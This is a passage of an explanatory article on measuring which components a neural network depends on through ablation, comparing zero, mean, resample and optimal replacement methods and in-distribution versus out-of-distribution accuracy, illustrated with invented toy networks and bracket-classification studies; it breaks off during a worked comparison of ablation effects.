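# Out-of-distribution accuracy as a test of which components a neural network depends on

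## What does it mean for a model to depend on a component?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. To find out how a trained network arrives at its answers, researchers often disable one part, run the network again and measure how much worse it does, much as in lesion studies in neuroscience. They conclude that the network depended on the part if accuracy collapses, and tend to conclude that it did not if accuracy holds.

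However, the drop in accuracy is always measured on a particular set of test examples. Removing a component can have no effect on accuracy for examples like those in the training data, yet sharply reduce accuracy on other kinds of examples, or occasionally improve it. This is a problem for any explanation of a network that has been checked only on familiar data.

### The parts of a transformer

Many of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication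 channel between layers.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over the tokens it can draw on. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then mixes information from those tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the word "bank". Alone it suggests a financial institution, but with "water", "mud" and "fish" nearby it should mean a riverbank, and attention heads bring in the context needed to distinguish the two.

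Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on one token's vector at a time. Each contains many units called neurons. A neuron responds more or less strongly to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector of its own in proportion to that response, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Because heads and feed-forward layers both contribute by addition, the final scores for the possible next tokens come out as a sum:

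scores = (initial vector + sum of head outputs + sum of feed-forward outputs) × W_U

Here W_U is a matrix of weights that turns the final vector into one score per token, and the formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Removing a component deletes its term from the sum. The terms of later components may also change, because those components compute their outputs from a running total that included the removed term.

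A *component* is any part of a trained network that a researcher can alter separately: an attention head, a layer, a neuron, or a direction in the network's activations. Activations are the numbers that the network produces on a given input, and a direction is a weighted combination of them, so it can spread over many neurons. The number of components depends heavily on the unit chosen. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) worked with language models that had between 234 and 1,188 components when they counted heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted neurons.

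### Ablation and the ablation effect

*Ablation* replaces a component's output, or its attention pattern, with an uninformative value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The simplest version, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives as an example, replaces a layer's output with a vector of zeros. Other versions use an average over many inputs or a value from a different input. The rest of the network keeps its trained weights, with no retraining after the ablation.

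The *ablation effect* of a component C on a dataset D is the accuracy that the network M loses:

E_D(C) = Acc_D(M) − Acc_D(M without C)

If a network's accuracy on D is 95%, and 60% with an attention head ablated, the head's ablation effect on D is 35 percentage points. The effect is negative when ablation raises accuracy.

The subscript D is needed because E(C) is defined only relative to a dataset, just as accuracy is defined only relative to a test. Li and Subramani measure nearly the same quantity and note that everything they derive from it depends on the task through its examples. Two kinds of dataset matter most here. *In-distribution* (ID) data are examples held out from training that come from the same source in the same way as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, or shifted data, come from a different source or selection procedure, and may contain longer sentences,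 for example, or sentences in which a usual clue is missing.

A large effect on one dataset can also mislead, because the component may have a large effect on every task. Li and Subramani looked for the components that mattered to each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, then ablated each task's components and tested on all six. When the components were heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own components hurt it only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, depending on the selection method. To account for the damage caused by removing any components at all, Li and Subramani also ablated random sets of the same size and mix of component types, and counted only the damage beyond that. For a Boolean logic task, this excess was small, even though largely the same components had been selected across examples.

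E_D(C) is also an average. It is zero when an ablation turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, or when it makes the model less confident in every correct answer without changing any answers.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely active

People often say that a component is "important" for a behaviour, but the claim is vague. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) sharpen a hypothesis of this kind by replacing "important" with "necessary", which can be tested by ablation. If the component is necessary, ablating it should reduce test accuracy. They add that because the network was trained with the component in place, ablation can show that this network needs the component, but not that a network must develop such a component to do the task.

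A sufficiency test instead ablates everything except a chosen set of components, to see whether that set reproduces the behaviour by itself. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) uses this test on a model of protein sequences. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a search through the 46,080 components of a language model typically needed to keep only eight to reproduce a given prediction. Where the search succeeded, the eight components with the largest contributions reproduced the prediction 7% of the time, and eight random ones never did in 115 attempts. When a kept set fails, it is usually because one of its components has lost inputs from components that the test set to zero. For some predictions, the search added 489 components on average and still did not recover the right token.

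A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why with two small circuits (a circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out some behaviour). In the first, component C produces the right output if A *or* B supplies a signal. Disrupting only one of them doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies the signal. If both signals are missing, restoring either one brings the output back, so each is sufficient but not necessary. In the second circuit, C requires signals from A *and* B. Disrupting either one breaks the output, and if both signals are missing, restoring only one doesn't bring the output back, so each is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers can contain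 both arrangements, with redundant heads forming "or" circuits and heads that build on earlier heads forming "and" circuits.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a theorem about the "or" case in a simplified one-block model. When several components each carry enough signal to flip the output, inserting any one component's signal flips it, but ablating any single component does not. Without further assumptions, the size of either effect puts no limit on the size of the other.

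The weakest claim is that a component is active during the behaviour, or that its activity correlates with the right answer. This is by far the easiest claim to establish, but it does not imply that the network uses the component. Leavitt and Morcos describe a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated it, the network's ability to classify sentiment hardly changed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar result across 59 models. Models with attention heads that pick out the main auxiliary verb of a sentence were more likely to follow grammatical structure on shifted data. Yet ablating these heads, in either of two ways, left ID accuracy perfect in every model and barely changed OOD accuracy on average.

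Beckmann and Queloz describe the same contrast as one between a passive correlate and a causal lever. Their example of a lever is a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. When researchers set its activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction causally influences the model's output, but not whether the model needs it to answer ordinary questions about the bridge correctly.

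Researchers are not always careful about these differences in their published claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They call the exercise a pilot and attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to bad experiments.

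### An invented example

The following network is invented, and far tidier than any real one. It receives two different whole numbers and must say whether the first is larger. In every training example the numbers differ in length, such as 7 and 4,312. Two components do all the work:

- Component A counts digits. It adds +1 to a running total if the first number is longer, −1 if the second is longer, and 0 if the lengths are equal.
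- Component B compares the actual values. It adds +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if the second is.

The network outputs "yes" if the total is positive, "no" if it is negative, and a random answer if it is zero. Ablating a component sets its contribution to zero. The ID test set consists of new pairs of unequal length, and the OOD test set consists of pairs of equal length, such as 4,312 and 7,190.

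| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Without A | 100% | 100% |
| Without B | 100% | 50% |
| Without A and B | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who has only the ID column and removes one component at a time will find E_ID(A) = 0 and E_ID(B) = 0, and may well report that the network needs neither. But the network needs at least one of them, because removing both reduces accuracy to chance. As in the "or" circuit, each component is sufficient on ID data, so neither is necessary. On the shifted pairs, removing A still has no effect, but removing B lowers accuracy by 50 points, so B is necessary there and A is useless.

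The researcher needs shifted data, such as the pair 4,312 and 7,190, to tell A and B apart by their behaviour. Removing both components on ID data does reveal that something is redundant, but the result is the same for A as for B, so it doesn't show which of them will matter elsewhere. Searching for such pairs blindly in a real network also takes a lot of computation, because 1,188 components make about 705,000 pairs, and the redundancy may involve more than two components. Using a finer measure than accuracy doesn't separate A from B either. With both present, the total on an ID pair is +2 or −2, and removing either one shrinks it to +1 or −1. Watching their activity doesn't help, because their outputs on ID pairs are identical.

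Researchers run ablations because trained networks don't come with definitions like the ones above, which make the difference between A and B obvious.

### A fact about the model, or about the model on certain inputs?

One view is that we can't say whether the invented network depends on B until we specify the inputs. On this view, the complete answer is that the network depends on B for pairs of equal length and not for pairs of unequal length. The formula fits this view because it includes D, and the usual advice about method fits it too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results from activation patching, in which researchers overwrite activations with values saved from another run, do not cover behaviour outside the prompts used. McGrath and colleagues tie importance to a given input, and expect the damage to carry over to similar inputs only if the network's internal mechanisms generalise.

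The other answer is that the network depends on B even on ID data, because its weights are the same in both columns of the table. B compares values on ID pairs too, but this doesn't show because A agrees with it there. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking and weighing won't distinguish them, but a magnet will do so immediately. They use the example to show that what an investigator can discover depends on the interactions available. But most people would also say that the filing was magnetised before the magnet arrived. In the same way, shifted data would reveal a dependence on B that was already there.

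Both answers have problems. If dependence is always relative to a dataset, the result of an ablation study on ID data applies only to that data. Other data can't prove it wrong, but people usually study a network's components because they want to know what it will do next. If dependence belongs to the network itself, someone has to decide which inputs count as evidence of it. Without any restriction, almost any component will matter on some input, however contrived, and "the model depends on C" becomes true of nearly every component. But any sensible restriction, such as to inputs the network might plausibly receive, makes dependence relative to a dataset again.

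The two views disagree about a single entry, E_ID(B) = 0. If dependence is relative to inputs, that zero is correct and complete. If dependence is a property of the network, the zero is a false negative, and it would still be zero with an ID test set of a million pairs.

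## How is a component removed, and what does each method measure?

To compute "M without C" in the formula for the ablation effect, the researcher has to choose a value to replace C's output. Later layers of a transformer still take in a vector where that output used to be, and there is no vector that inherently represents a missing component. Different replacement values can give the same component very different ablation effects.

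In the formulas below, a(x) is the component's output on input x, and v is the value that replaces it.

### Zero, mean and resampling

Zero ablation uses the simplest value:

v = 0

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, which deletes everything the component contributes, including any fixed amount it adds on every input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output into two parts, a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average output over a reference dataset and δ(x) is the departure from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Because the later layers were trained with μ always present, removing it can do damage unrelated to the current input. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments but call zero an arbitrary value, and they reran those experiments with means as a check.

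Mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x):

v = average of a(x′) over all inputs x′ in a reference dataset R

Resample ablation takes the component's output on a single other input:

v = a(x′), for one x′ drawn at random from R

Both methods remove the information that distinguishes x from the other inputs in R. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that they keep whatever is constant across R. For example, if the next word is a person's name for every sentence in R, the mean still encodes that a name comes next, but not which name. Researchers often choose R with this in mind. In counterfactual ablation, they go further and pair each input with a copy altered only in the detail under study.

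Mean ablation can set a component's output to a value that the component never produces. In the invented network that compares two numbers, component B outputs +1 or −1, so its mean over balanced data is 0. With B's output at 0, component A alone determines the answer, which is correct on every ID pair, so accuracy stays at 100%. Resampling always uses a value that B does produce, but half the time that value favors the wrong answer. On those pairs B cancels A, the network's output is a random guess, and ID accuracy falls to 75%. E_ID(B) is therefore 0 under mean ablation and 25 points under resampling.

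### Uniform attention

Another method changes only an attention head's pattern, the weights w_ij in the sum that the head computes for token i:

output = w_i1 u_1 + w_i2 u_2 + … + w_ii u_i

Here u_j is the content that the head reads from token j. Uniform attention ablation sets every weight to the same value:

w_ij = 1/i for every j from 1 to i

Making a head's attention uniform turns its output into a plain average of the content of all the tokens it can draw on. This ablation removes the head's selection of some tokens over others, but the head still passes on token content. If a head reads +1 from each opening bracket and −1 from each closing bracket, the average is zero exactly when the two kinds are equally frequent, so a network can still compare the counts after the ablation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* applies this method to models that classify strings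 of brackets, and cites an earlier proof that a transformer can use uniform attention alone to check whether brackets balance.

A drop in accuracy under this method is evidence that the trained model used selective attention. If accuracy holds, the model may still need what the head does with the average.

### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about x that the original output carried and later components needed. What they call spoofing inserts wrong information. This may make the network treat x as some other input x′, or it may conflict with the information in the remaining components and put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

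Deleting a component's information can produce a much smaller loss than replacing it with misleading information, even though the component is equally important in both cases. For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the researcher deletes the component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the loss (measured as the divergence from the original prediction) is log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead substitutes the output that the component produces for the other input, the classifier assigns all its probability to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

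Miller and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model, on a task where the model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every component's output with its mean, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance. When they used resampled outputs instead, it scored 0%, because the replacements always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

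Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. Their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does least harm:

v = a*, the constant c that minimises the average over D of Loss(M(x) with output c, M(x))

Because a* is the same for every x, it carries no information about which input the network is processing. The replacement values in zero, mean and resample ablation don't carry this information either. Among all such methods, optimal ablation increases the loss least. This is because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and the best constant can't do worse than that average. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under the other methods must be spoofing. To estimate a*, they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

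The mean is the best constant to replace a component's output with if the rest of the network is linear in that output and the loss is squared error, but language models are far from linear. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. If their reasoning is right, spoofing accounted for most of the loss measured by the other three methods.

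The search for the constant a* may find a value that activates mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this but argue that a network is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms because redundancy wastes capacity. That argument is weaker for networks that do contain redundant components. Li and Janson also accept that some spoofing can remain, for example when a component normally carries such exact information that no single value is a good compromise across inputs.

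Their loss also compares the ablated model with the intact model instead of with the correct answers, so it can't show that removing a component improved the model. An ablation effect measured in accuracy can show this, because it is negative when accuracy rises.

### Two senses of "out of distribution"

So far, "out of distribution" has described inputs. In discussions of ablation, it often describes activations that the network never produces without intervention. The two senses are independent, because an ablation can produce such activations on an ordinary sentence, while an intact network doesn't produce them even on a very strange one.

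Li and Janson argue that almost any internal intervention is out of distribution in the second sense. A neuron's value is usually nearly predictable from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone produces a combination that has almost no chance of occurring naturally, even if the new value is common by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a pair of activation values always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. Enough swaps of this kind can produce a point outside any region that isn't a box aligned with the axes.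 They also measured three popular kinds of intervention in language models and found that each produced activations that differed from natural ones.

If nearly every ablation is abnormal in this sense, abnormality alone can't discredit a result. Li and Janson point out that a replacement does no harm when later components process it as they would the original, however unnatural the combination. They add that a natural combination can still mislead by making the network process x as if it were x′. Grant and colleagues similarly call a divergence harmless to many claims if the rest of the network computes the same output with or without it.

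Their harmful cases are more worrying for a comparison of ID and OOD accuracy. In one small hand-built network, three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. No natural example activates the third unit. When they added the average difference between the two classes to an example of class B, the network switched to A as expected, but only because this activated the third unit. The result looked like a confirmation, even though it depended on a unit that the network doesn't use for natural examples.

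An extended version of the network adds a signal from the surrounding context and a third class, C. After the same intervention, the answer stayed at A when the signal was below 0.75 and changed to C when it was above. Without the intervention, the network answers C only if the signal is at least 1. A researcher who tested only in contexts with a weak signal would miss this problem.

Because shifted data change the context, an ablation could in principle push a network into an abnormal state that does no damage on ID inputs and a lot of damage on OOD inputs, even if the network depends on the component no more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Grant and colleagues show with hand-built networks that this is possible, but not how often it happens in trained models. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts.

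### How much the scores move

Miller and colleagues studied *faithfulness*, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces what the full model does on a stated dataset. Researchers usually measure it with a sufficiency test, in which they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers have to make when running this test.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads, whole layers, neurons or learned features |
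| What to replace | A unit's output everywhere, its input to one later unit, or a whole path through the network |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled value or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the claimed circuit |
| Direction | Disrupt a run on a normal input, or restore a run on an altered one |
| Set of components | The circuit, or everything outside it |

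Of the seven earlier studies compared, no two had made the same six choices. A re-test of a well-known circuit for the "Mary and John" task shows how much this matters. The score is the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The original study had reported 87%. Replacing connections between units instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially, and also limiting the ablation to particular token positions brought the median well over 100%. Scores were lower with resampled values than with means, and lower when ablating at every position than at particular ones. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

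Even small details of the calculation affected the score. It rose steadily as more sentences went into the mean, and it was much higher when a percentage was calculated for each sentence before averaging. It also varied widely between sentences under any one method. The athlete circuit and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions showed similar sensitivity.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single removal method is correct, because the method partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from compiling a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary, but it looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. An earlier study had used resampling to search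 for this circuit, compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and found mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both, all three search algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

Some more recent comparisons have found much closer agreement between replacement methods. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five attention heads most important for grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked groups of components in GPT-2 small by their role in recalling facts, and the first feed-forward layer ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from a paired input.

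*Through the Looking Glass* suggests why the studies disagree. When the researchers removed the few components that mattered for a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and only 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better because they also deleted components that had been suppressing the prediction, not because of the components that were kept. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to languages with little training data, reports a similar case. Under zero ablation, one comparison set of heads preserved about 70% of a Llama model's accuracy by itself, yet removing that set lowered accuracy by less than 6%.

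The accuracy of a component ranking can also depend on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, by ranking heads on their individual ablation effects. The ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that some gradient-based ranking methods did well when replacement values came from other inputs and considerably worse with zeros. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers one explanation for such differences. It treats zero, mean and resample ablation as uncontrolled doses of a single intervention, with the data setting the dose for each prompt.

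Removal methods agree best when only one or a few components are removed, as is usual in comparisons of ID and OOD accuracy. However, the experiments that showed this agreement changed only the replacement value and kept the test data the same. They did not test whether the methods still agree when the test data shift and the replacement value stays fixed.

### Which data should the mean come from?

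In-distribution data are the natural choice for computing a mean because they are plentiful, but the resulting mean may be badly misleading on out-of-distribution inputs.

Consider another invented network, which reads a product review and must say whether more than half of its words are positive. Component P adds the number of positive words to a total. Component L subtracts half the length of the review. The network answers "yes" if the total is above zero. ID reviews have 18 to 22 words, 20 on average, of which either 5 or 15 are positive, equally often. OOD reviews have 58 to 62 words, 60 on average, of which either 20 or 40 are positive. A researcher now ablates L:

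| Value written in place of L's output | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| ID mean (−10) | 100% | 50% |
| Mean of each test set (−10 for ID, −30 for OOD) | 100% | 100% |

Replacing L with its ID mean has no effect on ID accuracy but lowers OOD accuracy by 50 points. OOD accuracy falls because the network subtracts 10 from the count for a 60-word review, when it should subtract about 30. Replacing L with its mean over the OOD reviews instead has no effect on OOD accuracy. The ID-mean result alone would suggest that L matters only under shift.

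The control is therefore to recompute the mean on each evaluation set and compare:

part due to the ID mean = E_OOD(C, using the ID mean) − E_OOD(C, using the OOD mean)

If the difference is close to zero, it didn't matter which dataset the mean came from. If the difference is large, the OOD effect depends on the change in the component's average output between the two datasets, not on how its output varies from one OOD input to the next.

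A large difference doesn't necessarily mean the original effect is an artefact. In the review network, L is the only component that detects length, and the intact network handles long reviews because L's output changes with length. Replacing that output with the OOD mean of −30 hides this dependence, because the value gives the ablated network the typical length of the new reviews. The ID mean tests whether the network can do without L's adjustment to the shift, while the OOD mean tests whether it can do without L's response to individual reviews.

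Resampling can produce a more clear-cut error. In the network that compares numbers, component A outputs 0 whenever the numbers have equal length, so it contributes nothing on the OOD pairs. But if its replacement values come from ID pairs, they are +1 or −1 at random. They cancel B's output half the time, and OOD accuracy falls to 75%, which gives a useless component an ablation effect of 25 points. The effect disappears when the replacement values come from OOD pairs.

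The OOD mean can hide a component's effect when every OOD input has the same correct answer. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, for example, every OOD bracket string breaks the nesting rule. Suppose that one head outputs a fixed signal whenever a string breaks the rule, and that the network depends on this signal to reject the string. The head's output is then identical on every OOD string, so replacing it with its OOD mean changes nothing, and the head appears to have no effect. An optimal constant fitted to those strings has the same flaw, because the search can select whatever value forces the usual answer. The ID mean is the better choice here because it averages over both strings that obey the rule and strings that break it.

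Taking the mean from the wrong data is also a practical problem. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* replaced the outputs of heads with averages from the source language while testing on other languages. As a check, the researchers repeated the tests with zeros, and the selected heads still mattered. Neither zero ablation nor uniform attention depends on a reference dataset, so an outdated mean can't cause an OOD effect under either method. The bracket study used uniform attention for its main results and found the same general pattern with mean ablation, so the choice of mean is unlikely to explain its OOD effects. However, uniform attention can still put the network into states it would never reach by itself.

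## What must a test on shifted data look like to separate two mechanisms?

An ablation can separate two mechanisms only on inputs where they give different answers, such as the pairs of equal length in the number-comparison example. To run the same test on a trained network, a researcher needs some idea of which rules the network might use, and inputs on which those rules give different answers.

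### Rules that fit the training data equally well

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a grid puzzle in which the solver has to infer from five worked examples how thick a border to draw around a shape. A geometric rule takes the thickness from the side of the shape, and an arithmetic rule calculates it with a formula. The two rules agree on all five examples, but on the test grid, which contains a 4 × 4 square, the geometric rule correctly gives 4 and the arithmetic rule gives 5. Both rules pass a check against the examples, so repeating that check can't correct a wrong choice.

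*Position* (2024) makes the same point formally for language models. Suppose a model learns from sequences in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. No such sequence begins with "abaa", so that prompt has probability zero in the training data, and how well a model fits the data does not depend on how it continues the prompt. The training sequences follow two rules, that the counts are equal and that no a comes after a b. The prompt breaks the second rule, but a model could still satisfy the first by adding two b's. Two models can fit the training data perfectly and differ in whether they do this. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts of this kind to compare network architectures.

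A *diagnostic set* is an OOD test set on which two rules that agree on all ID data give different answers. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) trained networks on sentences that fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure, then tested which rule each network followed on sentences where the two rules differed. The bracket study discussed below borrows this design.

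Another way to build a diagnostic set is to reverse a clue. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on data in which certain tokens tended to play certain roles, and swapped the roles in the test prompts. Models with a 100-token vocabulary failed the swapped test if the association had been perfect in training. Models with larger vocabularies passed at every strength of association. Reversing a clue is a better test than deleting it, because a model that relies on the clue may still guess correctly when it is missing, but will be led to the wrong answer when it is reversed.

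### Two rules for brackets

The models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* read a string of brackets and answer True or False. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, c(j) the number of closing brackets, and n the length of the string. Two rules fit the training data:

- EQUAL-COUNT answers True if o(n) = c(n).
- NESTED answers True if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

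Both rules require equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. NESTED also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when counted from left to right.

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
|(()) | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | ID |
| (()( | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | ID |
|)()) | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | ID |
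|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | OOD |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | OOD |

Half of the ID strings satisfy both rules, and the other half satisfy neither. To make an OOD string, the researchers shuffled equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discarded the result if it was nested. They tested each model on 1,000 strings of each kind, all between 2 and 40 brackets long.

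They score OOD answers against NESTED, so a model that follows NESTED perfectly gets 100%. A model that follows EQUAL-COUNT perfectly gets 0%, as 66 of the 270 models did. These 66 models aren't failing in any ordinary sense, because they apply a rule consistently that the training data supported just as well. Each OOD string has only two possible answers, and the rules take one each, which means that:

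OOD accuracy under EQUAL-COUNT = 100% − OOD accuracy under NESTED

Scoring against the other rule therefore reverses the sign of the ablation effect without changing its size. An ablation that raises OOD accuracy by 20 points when scored against NESTED raises the model's agreement with NESTED by 20 points and lowers its agreement with EQUAL-COUNT by the same amount. This is an improvement only if the researcher wanted the model to follow NESTED.

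A model that scores near 50% can also be following a systematic rule, though the score alone might suggest it is guessing. Eighteen of the one-layer models scored about 55% on OOD strings and gave nearly identical answers. On these strings, they answered True if the first symbol was an opening bracket and False otherwise, and about 55% of the strings begin with a closing bracket. This FIRST-SYMBOL rule would get only about 75% on ID strings, where the same models scored at least 99%, so they must have been doing something else there.

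### When every correct answer is False

The correct answer for every OOD string in this task is False, so a model that always answers False gets 50% on ID strings and 100% on OOD strings.

Ablating a component can raise OOD accuracy without making the model better at recognising nesting. Suppose a model gives each string a score and answers True if the score is above some threshold. If removing a component lowers every score by the same amount, some OOD strings drop below the threshold and are correctly answered False, so OOD accuracy rises. ID accuracy may not reveal the problem, because the scores of nested ID strings may be high enough to stay above the threshold. A bias towards False is plausible in these models. Early in training they tended to answer False on OOD strings, which the researchers think is probably because the False training examples are much more varied than the True ones.

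The usual remedy is to balance the labels, but that is impossible here. Every NESTED string is also EQUAL-COUNT, so the two rules disagree only on strings that are EQUAL-COUNT but not NESTED, and the answer for all of those is False.

A partial remedy is to add nested strings from the ID test set and average the accuracy on the two groups. A model that always answers False now gets 50%, as does one that follows EQUAL-COUNT, and a model that follows NESTED still gets 100%. However, this average still rewards a shift in the threshold, as the following invented numbers show:

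| | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Answers True on nested strings (H) | 99% | 94% |
| Answers True on OOD strings (FA) | 70% | 40% |
| OOD accuracy | 30% | 60% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 64.5% | 77% |
| d′ | 1.80 | 1.81 |

The last row comes from signal-detection theory, which separates how well an observer tells two kinds of input apart from how readily the observer says yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models and gives the formulas:

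d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, d′ measures the ability to discriminate, and c is the position of the threshold. In the table, OOD accuracy doubles while d′ hardly changes and c rises from −1.43 to −0.65, so the ablation only made the model more reluctant to answer True.

d′ has limits of its own. It is infinite or undefined when either rate is exactly 0 or 100%, as it would be for the 66 models that answer True on every OOD string. The formula also assumes that scores are equally spread out for both kinds of input. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every language model it examined. A measure called AUROC avoids both difficulties by using the scores directly. For brackets, it would be the probability that a random nested string gets a higher score than a random OOD string. Lowering every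 score by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

Matched pairs make the comparison stricter. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) groups minimally different examples and counts a model as consistent only if it answers the whole group correctly. Swapping the third and fifth symbols of `()(())` gives `())(()`, which has the same length, counts, first symbol and last symbol, but isn't nested. NESTED separates the two strings, while EQUAL-COUNT, FIRST-SYMBOL and a constant answer do not. A threshold shift can still raise the number of consistent pairs, so counting how often the nested string gets the higher score is safer.

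Another option is to change the task. The bracket study also trained models to turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front produces "Doesn't", and a rule that moves the main auxiliary produces "Does". Swapping the two auxiliaries in the statement swaps the answers, so a researcher can balance the labels to keep a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer.

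Real models can gain accuracy on one label while losing it on the other. HANS, a test introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), measures how well a model judges whether one sentence implies another, and includes pairs with both answers. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) used a training method meant to discourage shortcuts. On one type of HANS pair, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 50.2% where the answer was "no" and fell from 99.0% to 90.9% where it was "yes". From those averages, d′, a measure of how well the model distinguishes "yes" pairs from "no" pairs, was 1.48 before and 1.34 after, so greater reluctance to answer "yes" could account for the whole gain. The calculation is rough because results varied by several points between runs. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) scores only "no" pairs in its main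 OOD tests, so losses on "yes" pairs don't affect its OOD accuracy.

### Comparing the two ablation effects

To find out whether a component matters more on shifted data, the quantity to compute is the difference between its two ablation effects:

Δ(C) = E_OOD(C) − E_ID(C)

A large E_OOD alone isn't enough, because the component might matter just as much on ID data. Here is an invented result for one attention head, with 1,000 examples in each set:

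| | Intact correct | Ablated correct | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 996 | 986 | 12 | 2 | 1.0 points |
| OOD | 820 | 670 | 190 | 40 | 15.0 points |

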